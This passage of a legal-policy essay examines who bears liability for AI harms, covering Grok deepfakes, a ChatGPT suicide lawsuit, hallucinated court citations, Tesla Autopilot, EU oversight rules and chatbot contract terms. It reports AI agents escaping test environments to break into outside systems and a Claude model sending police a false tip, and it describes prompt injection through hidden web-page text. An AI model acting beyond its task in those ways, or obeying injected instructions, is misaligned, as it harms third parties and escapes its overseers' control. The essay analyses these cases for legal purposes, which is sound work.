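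xAI also had another option. Within about two weeks of Musk's warning, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters still obtained some sexualised images afterwards, so the block was imperfect, but the company could have tried it before the women were harmed.

Despite the warning, women whose images Grok altered have brought a proposed class action against the company. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but has not decided whether the company is liable. European lawmakers have acted against the tools as well as the people who use them, with a ban on AI "nudification" apps that took effect on 2 December 2026.

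### How far a company must plan ahead

Almost everyone accepts that companies should plan for some misuse. They disagree about how much, and the answer differs for minors, people in crisis and determined wrongdoers.

Teenagers are the easiest group to foresee. The plaintiffs' petition to the Superior Court of California cites a Pew Research finding that twice as many American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. A company with that many young users cannot treat a 16-year-old as unexpected, even if he ignored an age rule. Companies should not leave children to protect themselves, even if a chatbot made safe for every child would be a worse tool for adults, which was Altman's point about freedom. That drawback is a reason to find out which users are children, although doing so reduces privacy.

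When users are in crisis, much depends on whether the legal test is foreseeable harm to an individual or to a group. OpenAI could predict that many of its users would be suicidal, but not that Adam Raine in particular would die. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15 per cent of 900 million is 1.35 million people. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew at the time, but nobody running a service that size could have thought the number was small.

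The same figure explains why OpenAI resists a broad duty to intervene. If one in 10,000 of those people were about to attempt suicide, alerting the emergency services about all of them would mean 9,999 unnecessary calls for each necessary one. Some of those unnecessary calls would do harm, and people who expected a call might stop confiding in anyone. But the number of people affected is no argument against a duty to train a model not to encourage suicide, because that duty applies to every conversation and OpenAI can meet it without knowing which user is in danger.

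Companies have the best case for limiting their responsibility when the user is a determined wrongdoer. Someone who spreads his plan over a dozen innocent questions will get answers from a chatbot, as he would from a library. A reasonable duty would cover obviously harmful requests, like those for the Grok images, and accounts the company has already flagged as dangerous. It would not make the company responsible for every crime involving a chatbot.

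### Guilty users and liable companies

The law has seldom limited a company's responsibility to whatever blame the user doesn't deserve, though Musk's warning and OpenAI's answer in *Raine* could both give that impression. In a 1997 case before Florida's Supreme Court, a stranger had shot someone in a Wal-Mart car park, and the victim sued the businesses over poor security. The court refused to let them reduce what they owed by assigning part of the fault to the gunman, because he was the danger they should have guarded against.

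Florida's legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, so juries there must now consider the attacker's share. Suppose a jury put 80 per cent of the fault for a $1 million injury on a gunman and 20 per cent on an AI company. The gunman would go to prison whichever rule applied, but the company would owe the victim $200,000 under the own-share rule that a16z favours and the full $1 million under a rule like the one from 1997.

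When a user harms himself, however, his own fault counts against his claim. If the jury assigned him 80 per cent of the fault, he would recover $200,000 in California and nothing in states that bar claims by anyone mostly at fault. In a case like Adam Raine's, the jury should consider his age and state of mind when setting these percentages. It can also consider whether he broke the terms of use, but a breach should count for fairly little if the company had every reason to expect one from a boy in his condition.

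## Who answers when a person supervises an AI

People who break no rule may still have to answer for an AI system because supervising it is their job. Lawyers sign briefs that a chatbot helped write, drivers monitor cars that steer themselves, and a growing number of people use software agents to shop or answer email. All of them have to catch the system's mistakes, but they differ greatly in whether they have the knowledge, ability and authority to do so with reasonable effort.

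### Lawyers who sign the brief

In 2023 two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers defended them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge was punishing them for defending the citations as well as for the original mistake.

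Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet.

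Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, developers have done more than lawyers to reduce a mistake that lawyers had strong reasons to avoid. But courts have also imposed some much heavier penalties since 2023. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights has banned a lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and wrong citations. We cannot tell from the figures how much of the decline came from lawyers taking more care.

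Lawyers still meet the four conditions better than most users, and after years of publicity they can hardly be unaware of the risk. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, advises lawyers to treat every AI document as a draft from a clerk on their first day and check every citation.

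Some lawyers find this harder than others. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database and found that 90 per cent of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers. Half were solo practices. This may be partly because many American firms are small, but small firms also have less help and less time. Some of the lawyers had used products sold specifically for legal research.

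Pfefferkorn concludes that lawyers must take responsibility for every word they sign, and that the companies selling these products must not exaggerate their reliability. This division is sensible because a lawyer can easily check whether a case exists, and only the vendor can correct its own advertising.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which a Delaware judge took a lawyer's circumstances into account. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him was fair if he had no time to check the brief, though he could have refused to file it.

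By June 2026, about 60 per cent of the 1,058 American cases involved people representing themselves, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They are less likely than lawyers to know that chatbots invent court decisions. They can check for free whether a decision exists, but judging whether it supports their argument takes training.

Courts can allow for this. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma man suing his employer filed a motion with fictitious citations. The other side asked for $7,000 to cover its costs, but the judge fined him $500. By contrast, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Leniency towards the Oklahoma man was reasonable,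 but it left his opponents bearing most of the cost of his mistake.

### Clinicians who cannot see what the software sees

A doctor who approves an AI diagnosis often has no equivalent of the legal database a lawyer can check before signing a brief. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to detect tumours. The software may rely on patterns of pixels that people cannot see. If the hospital bought it for that reason, the doctor cannot verify its answer by looking at the scan.

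Htin goes too far in arguing that the burden of checking then "approaches infinity" and that the Hand formula stops working. A doctor who cannot see a tumour can often order another scan or a biopsy, which has a finite cost. If a check would cost more than the harm it could prevent, the formula still works and shows that the doctor was not negligent to skip it. A court can then apply the same formula to the hospital, which chose the software and could have tested it on old scans with known diagnoses.

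Lack of time is a more common problem. A radiologist who reads 80 scans a day and spends three extra minutes checking the software's marks on each needs four more hours a day. A hospital that wants this check has to give her fewer scans or hire someone else. If it does neither, it should not be able to blame her for missing checks she had no time to do.

Authority to overrule an AI can also be weaker than it looks. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and its predictions are discriminatory. A doctor who is formally free to reject an AI recommendation may face the same pressure.

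It is fair to expect a doctor to compare an AI's recommendation with what she knows independently, such as the patient's symptoms, allergies and history, but she should not have to vouch for a pattern she cannot see.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour for that road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

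The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial. McGee admitted that he understood Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He met all four conditions for a fair duty but failed to carry out that duty.

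But Tesla had a long record of his inattention. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot after repeated warnings, and he was one warning away from another when he crashed. Tesla did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Its manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet the company let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car also detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alert.

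The parties agreed that McGee was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash in the five seconds before it. Tesla had been better able to act during the preceding three months.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla (Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla owed only its share of the roughly $129 million in compensation, or about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

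McGee bore 67 per cent of the fault, which in most states would have barred him from recovering anything for himself, but it did not prevent Benavides's estate and Angulo from recovering damages.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups asked the appeals court to reverse the decision. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It says few cars then had the features the victims wanted: limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber also warns that carmakers will stop adding safety technology if juries punish them for not adding more.

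The brief is persuasive about braking, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake when nothing is in its way and cause a crash behind it. It is less persuasive about the other two features. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that tracked the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on highways, so limiting it to those roads would have removed only a use that Tesla advised against.

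Causation is a better argument for Tesla. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. A jury could reasonably think Autopilot made him more complacent, but nobody can know whether he would otherwise have kept his eyes on the road.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the accident. Whether Florida law allows an award this large is a separate question. The punitive damages are nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, though only about one and a half times the total compensation.

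Electrek reports that the Florida attorney general's arguments to the appeals court overlap with those behind a state bill to limit such liability. The bill died in committee in March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla has settled other cases. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a confidential settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 while Autopilot was on. The driver died and his brother was badly hurt. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. A company that encourages drivers to expect too much of its product weakens its argument that they knew they had to watch it.

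### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight before an accident happens. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls "providers", to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

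Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

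These articles come close to the four conditions. Training helps with knowledge, and the Act expressly mentions authority. The duties also fall on companies and public bodies, not on the employee who oversees a system for them. Under Article 26, a hospital that named a nurse as overseer would have to give her training and the power to reject a recommendation.

The weak point is the overseer's ability to catch errors. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A deployer could appoint a trained person with full authority to overrule the system, and that person could still approve nearly everything.

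Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of this objection in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence suggesting that people could not do what the policies asked. He also found that the policies made it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials could answer any complaint by pointing out that a human had the final say. When an algorithm failed, the blame could fall on the overseer instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

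Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This would be slow and could delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it assists, so the tool should always be compared with how people decide without it. But for decisions about prison, benefits or child custody, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

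Under Htin's proposal in the Harvard journal, negligence law would have a similar effect. A deployer would be negligent if it appointed an overseer without designing the work around the limits of human attention. A court that uses software to predict reoffending might have judges record their own reasoning before they see the score. Hospitals would train staff on examples of their software failing, much as pilots practise for equipment failures.

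Developers would have a duty to make their systems robust enough to supervise. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This is almost the reverse of a16z's proposed presumption against the user. Developers and deployers would also have to monitor their systems after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Htin adds that developers can often fix AI products with an online update, so they can legally be expected to make repairs quickly. On that reasoning, a carmaker whose records show a driver repeatedly ignoring warnings would have little excuse for leaving the feature unchanged.

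The plan gives overseers better information and makes companies pay for it. Its main weakness is the defence it offers developers. A company could document every step of an approved process and still sell a tool that nobody can supervise, and the paperwork would legitimise the tool, as Green says human oversight does. Courts could also ask for evidence that supervisors catch errors. A hospital might mix scans with known answers into its radiologists' normal work and count how many of the software's errors they catch. If they missed as large a share of those errors as Anthropic's testers missed of dangerous commands, the hospital could not treat their approval as a safeguard.

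### Personal agents

Reed and colleagues distinguish between a personal agent's goal, which the user sets, and the steps to reach it, which the agent chooses. For example, if the user asks for a pushchair under £200, the agent decides which shops to visit, what to compare and when to pay. Some agents can also recruit other AI systems to help them.

An agent has to read web pages to do this, and anyone can write a web page. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text written to give an AI system new instructions. A product review might contain a sentence, perhaps invisible to people, that tells shopping agents to pick a certain seller or pass on the customer's address. The model receives both its user's request and the page as text, and it cannot always distinguish instructions from material it should only read.

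OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online fraud, is unlikely ever to disappear completely. It advises users to keep an agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires logging in, to give it narrow instructions, and to check purchases and emails carefully before confirming them. When Anthropic introduced its browser agent in August 2025, it told users to start with sites they trusted and avoid those with financial, legal or medical information. In its own tests, prompt injection succeeded in 23.6 per cent of attempts without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model, but still called the risk meaningful.

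Much of this advice is reasonable. A user knows which accounts an agent needs for a task, controls them, and can disconnect the others in a few seconds. But avoiding sensitive sites makes the agent much less useful when the company is selling it to handle email and shopping. And it is unreasonable to expect users to notice a hidden instruction on a page they never open. The case for blaming the user is even weaker for prompt injection than for phishing, because the criminal manipulates the company's product instead of deceiving the user.

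Confirmation requests can work better here than in coding, because a request that shows the item, seller, price and delivery address gives the user something specific to check. They still have to be rare, or the user will probably stop reading them, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Suppose a man asks his agent for four printer cartridges and it orders four of the wrong model. Reed and colleagues note that a United Nations commission's model law on automated contracting, drafted for countries to adopt, would generally hold him to the purchase, unless the seller knew or should have realised that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. A shop has no reason to suspect that he owns a different printer, though it might have reason to ask about an order for 400 cartridges from a private address. A seller who planted the hostile text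 himself could not hold the man to the purchase.

In nearly every American state, the law lets software agents form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. This protects sellers, who cannot see what a buyer told the agent. In Britain and the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which lets them undo many ordinary mistakes at little cost to anyone.

Payment rules may help users less. American law limits what customers can lose through unauthorised bank transfers, but the limits do not usually cover transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login. It is unclear how courts would apply that exception to an AI agent, which is not a person.

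Even if the man owes the shop for the cartridges, he could have a fair claim to recover the loss from the agent's developer if he asked for the right model and the agent ignored him. The developer's terms may block that claim. Anthropic's, for example, make users responsible for "all Actions" taken on their behalf. Reed and colleagues observe that a person's legal responsibility for human agents or machines is not absolute and depends on what the person could foresee and what precautions they took. By that standard, the man should answer for making a vague request or giving the agent needless access to his bank account, but not for the agent disregarding a clear instruction.

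### Agents with no user to blame

In 2026 AI agents caused trouble on outside websites while still under their developers' control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the main incidents. Four non-profit groups brought the complaint against leading AI companies in November. It alleges that in July hundreds of agents got out of OpenAI's protected test environments and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. It also cites press reports of an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and of unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The groups want a court order against the companies, and their complaint gives only one side of the case.

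In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one incident, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the department called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

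The developer had built the model, chosen the task, and decided whether to connect it to the internet. It also had records of the model's actions and staff who knew the model well. No customer had written a careless request or approved the wrong action, so the developer could not attribute the model's actions to misuse by a user. This does not prove that anyone was negligent, since developers need realistic tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do.

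Most customers will not watch every step an agent takes, because the point of an agent is to save them work, though a customer who does watch might notice a strange action sooner than a company running thousands of tests. If an agent sends a false report to the police while the customer is asleep, a court should ask what the customer told it to do and what access he gave it. If he only asked it to find a plumber, the developer would bear the loss under Calabresi's test.

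## What the law lets companies pass on to users

A judge deciding who pays for an agent's mistake would look beyond Calabresi's test and ask what the parties had agreed, whether the product was defective, what warnings came with it and whether the injured person had been careless. Contracts can leave users with many financial losses, but they protect companies much less when a product injures someone, and hardly at all against people who never accepted the terms.

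### Contracts

Suppose a translator pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and one of its mistakes costs her a $3,000 job. Under terms like OpenAI's, which cap liability at $100 or the previous year's payments, whichever is greater, she could recover at most $240. She would first have to overcome the disclaimer, in which the company says it doesn't guarantee accurate output. American courts often enforce such clauses for purely financial losses if the user had a fair chance to read them.

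Companies have less freedom to pass on liability for injuries. Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) bars the seller of a new product from using a disclaimer, waiver or cap to defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to a person. The Restatement is a summary of American case law that courts often follow but don't have to. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops businesses from excluding or limiting their liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. If the father in the pharmacy case had taken the wrong dose himself, a line in the chain's terms would not have defeated his claim.

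OpenAI's American terms also send most disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury and little chance of appeal, and stop users from suing as a group. New users have 30 days to opt out. Such clauses matter most when many people each lose a little. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free. Few people would pursue that amount alone, but the US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce an arbitration clause on the grounds that it ruled out class actions. European consumers have more protection, since a clause that hinders their right to go to court may be unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms.

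None of these clauses binds a third party, so the daughter could sue the pharmacy chain or the developer for her whole loss. An indemnity would not reduce her claim, and few individual users could afford to pay one. Some users can also escape the terms, because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts.

### Answering for a chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount later. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused him a refund.

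Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also pointed out that the chatbot's message linked to the correct information, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. On the link, the tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, as quoted in McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The customer, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

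The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and this one found the airline negligent rather than automatically liable. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that Air Canada could have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot, but the airline gave the tribunal no such information. It also does not seem to have relied on any disclaimer. A company with good test records and a prominent disclaimer might do better, at least when the customer loses only money.

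A German court went further in 2026. A cosmetic medicine company's website chatbot had falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who managed the company, responsible for these claims regardless of the data behind the chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Canadian and German cases as early signs that companies will in effect be strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Two cases are limited evidence for that, especially since the Hamm court allowed an appeal and was applying a law against misleading advertising, not awarding damages.

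In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend the principle behind these rulings. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so a company that uses AI should be too. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software simply to avoid liability. The argument is strong because it requires no special rule for AI.

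Schneier and Sanders also accept that liability might make some AI services unprofitable, writing "We're OK with this outcome." That position is harder to defend when a service makes fewer mistakes than whatever people would use instead. They apply an error rate of about 10 per cent to more than five trillion Google searches a year and estimate that Google's AI summaries produce 16,000 errors a second. The true number is lower because not every search produces a summary, and most of the errors are harmless, as they acknowledge.

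Their principle can also make users liable. They write that AI agents act for "the person or organization that deploys them", which would include the man who sent an agent to buy printer cartridges. Yet they ask whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases its customers did not want. These positions are consistent if the man can pass his loss on to the company behind the agent.

A deployer held liable for a customer's loss, such as an airline or pharmacy, may want to recover the compensation it paid from the developer. Courts enforce liability caps and disclaimers more readily between companies than against consumers, so a small business may not recover that money.

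### Warnings and safer designs

American product liability law distinguishes defective design from failure to warn. Under section 2 of the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective because it lacked reasonable instructions or warnings about such a risk.

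The *Restatement (Second)* of 1965 let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and it did not treat a product as defective if following the warning made it safe to use. The 1998 *Restatement* rejects this. When a company can reasonably design out a risk, it must do so instead of using a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. One reason is that users may not notice a warning or may not be motivated enough to follow it.

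The Supreme Court of Texas applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned of the danger and showed a worker thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. Competitors were already making tyres less likely to explode in this way, and the court upheld a finding that the design was defective, even though the mechanic had ignored a specific and prominent warning.

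On this reasoning, the pharmacy assistant's line about mistakes would not help the chain much if the assistant could easily have asked which syrup the father had. A design claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be harder to bring. The injured person normally has to identify an alternative design that would have prevented the harm without making the product much worse, and a lawyer cannot simply point to a competitor's product, as one could with a tyre. American courts also have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, a central question in the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

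A failure-to-warn claim does not require proof that a safer design existed, but the company can argue that the user would have ignored a better warning. The experiments on chatbot notices support that argument, but they also make it harder for a company to present its notices as a serious safety measure. A company would have a poor defence if it knew that its assistant confused two strengths of syrup but warned only of "mistakes".

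### Dividing the loss

A user's carelessness can reduce what a liable company pays. Suppose a user suffers a $100,000 injury after following a chatbot's advice. A jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the user, 35 per cent on the deployer and 25 per cent on the developer. The table shows what the user can recover under the three main American rules, both in this case and if the jury instead puts 55 per cent of the fault on the user.

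| Rule | User 40% at fault | User 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in California | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| No recovery for a user mostly at fault, as in Texas | $60,000 | $0 |
| No recovery for any fault, as in Maryland | $0 | $0 |

Even if a warning did not excuse the design, the deployer can still argue that a user who ignored it deserves a larger share of the fault. In Texas, a jury that raised the user's share from 50 to 51 per cent would cost that user $50,000.

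Now suppose the injured person is the daughter, who was not at fault, and the jury assigns the 40 per cent of fault to her father. In a California negligence case, each company may have to pay all of her economic losses, such as hospital bills, but only its own share of the damages for her pain and suffering. If her bills are $30,000 and her pain and suffering is valued at $70,000, the companies together owe $30,000 plus 60 per cent of $70,000, or $72,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the deployer owes $30,000 plus its 35 per cent share of the $70,000, or $54,500. The father's mistake therefore reduces what his daughter gets from the companies.

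### Europe's new product rules

The daughter would fare better under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024). Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A software update that substantially changes a product counts as putting a new one on the market, so major new versions of existing chatbots should come under the new rules.

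The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a phone or over the internet. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a pharmacy chain that sold an assistant under its own brand could be liable along with the developer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

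A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, that use includes some misuse, such as by children or by people whose concentration lapses, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

Under Article 13, the injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate compensation, but a third party's conduct cannot. The father would count as a third party to his daughter's claim, so his failure to read the label would not reduce what a liable company owed her. National law might still let the company recover part of the money from him. Article 15 stops companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract.

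A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules address the concern that an injured person might lose a case because they lack the developer's internal records.

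The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is one important gap for chatbot users. The translator who lost a $3,000 job would get nothing under it.

The other gap is that information does not count as a product, according to the preamble. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The stronger argument is that a newspaper carries someone's advice, whereas a chatbot is built to produce answers, so a tendency to give dangerous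 ones is a fault in the software. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered a different set of claims, those based on negligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. The directive would have required courts to presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's negligence had caused an AI system's harmful output. For private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. Without the directive, negligence claims over AI depend on each country's own law.

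The EU has also tried to make people better at using AI. Article 4 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required developers and deployers to do their best to give their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, the Commission proposed instead requiring governments and itself to encourage such training. Neither version covers customers, such as the people who use a pharmacy's chatbot. A weaker duty would make it harder for an employer to claim that the law had ensured its staff could catch the software's mistakes.

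### American law in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when AI causes harm, so most cases depend on state law. Since January 2026, *California Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute would bar Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Utah adopted a narrower version in 2024 for breaches of its consumer protection laws.

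Companies can still blame users under the California rule, which expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The rule also applies to anyone who used the system, so a user whose agent posted a defamatory review could not escape liability just by saying that the agent acted alone. The user could still argue that they did not foresee the review and that the developer was at fault.

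A Texas law now in force also gives developers narrow protection, and an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would give them broader protection.

The main proposal in Congress to extend developers' liability is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the Senate by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A product could be defective because it was dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". If the user was under 18, a risk would be presumed not to be obvious, and developers would have to rebut that presumption to avoid liability on the grounds that it was. The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability.

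One part of the bill could backfire badly on users. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer "may be held liable to the same extent" as the developer would have been. Read literally, this could make a home user liable for a hidden fault in a foreign company's chatbot. The sponsors presumably had businesses in mind, and a court might read the clause that way, but the bill should explicitly exclude private users.

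In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. Unless it is enacted, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Senator Marsha Blackburn repeated its main headings in a much larger draft in March, but she had not introduced that draft when the law firm Manatt described it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

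Newer proposals respond to AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' targets as the "makers and users" of advanced models. Criminal liability is reasonable for someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's records, but it would be unfair to someone whose agent hacked a computer when asked to book a restaurant. Whether the law is fair to users therefore depends largely on what it requires them to have known or intended.

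The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes making only the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and explicitly excludes deployers and end users. Victims would not have to prove a defect. This would protect users from claims they could never pay, but lesser harms, such as those from a wrong dose or a bad translation, would still come under ordinary law.

### Replacing state law

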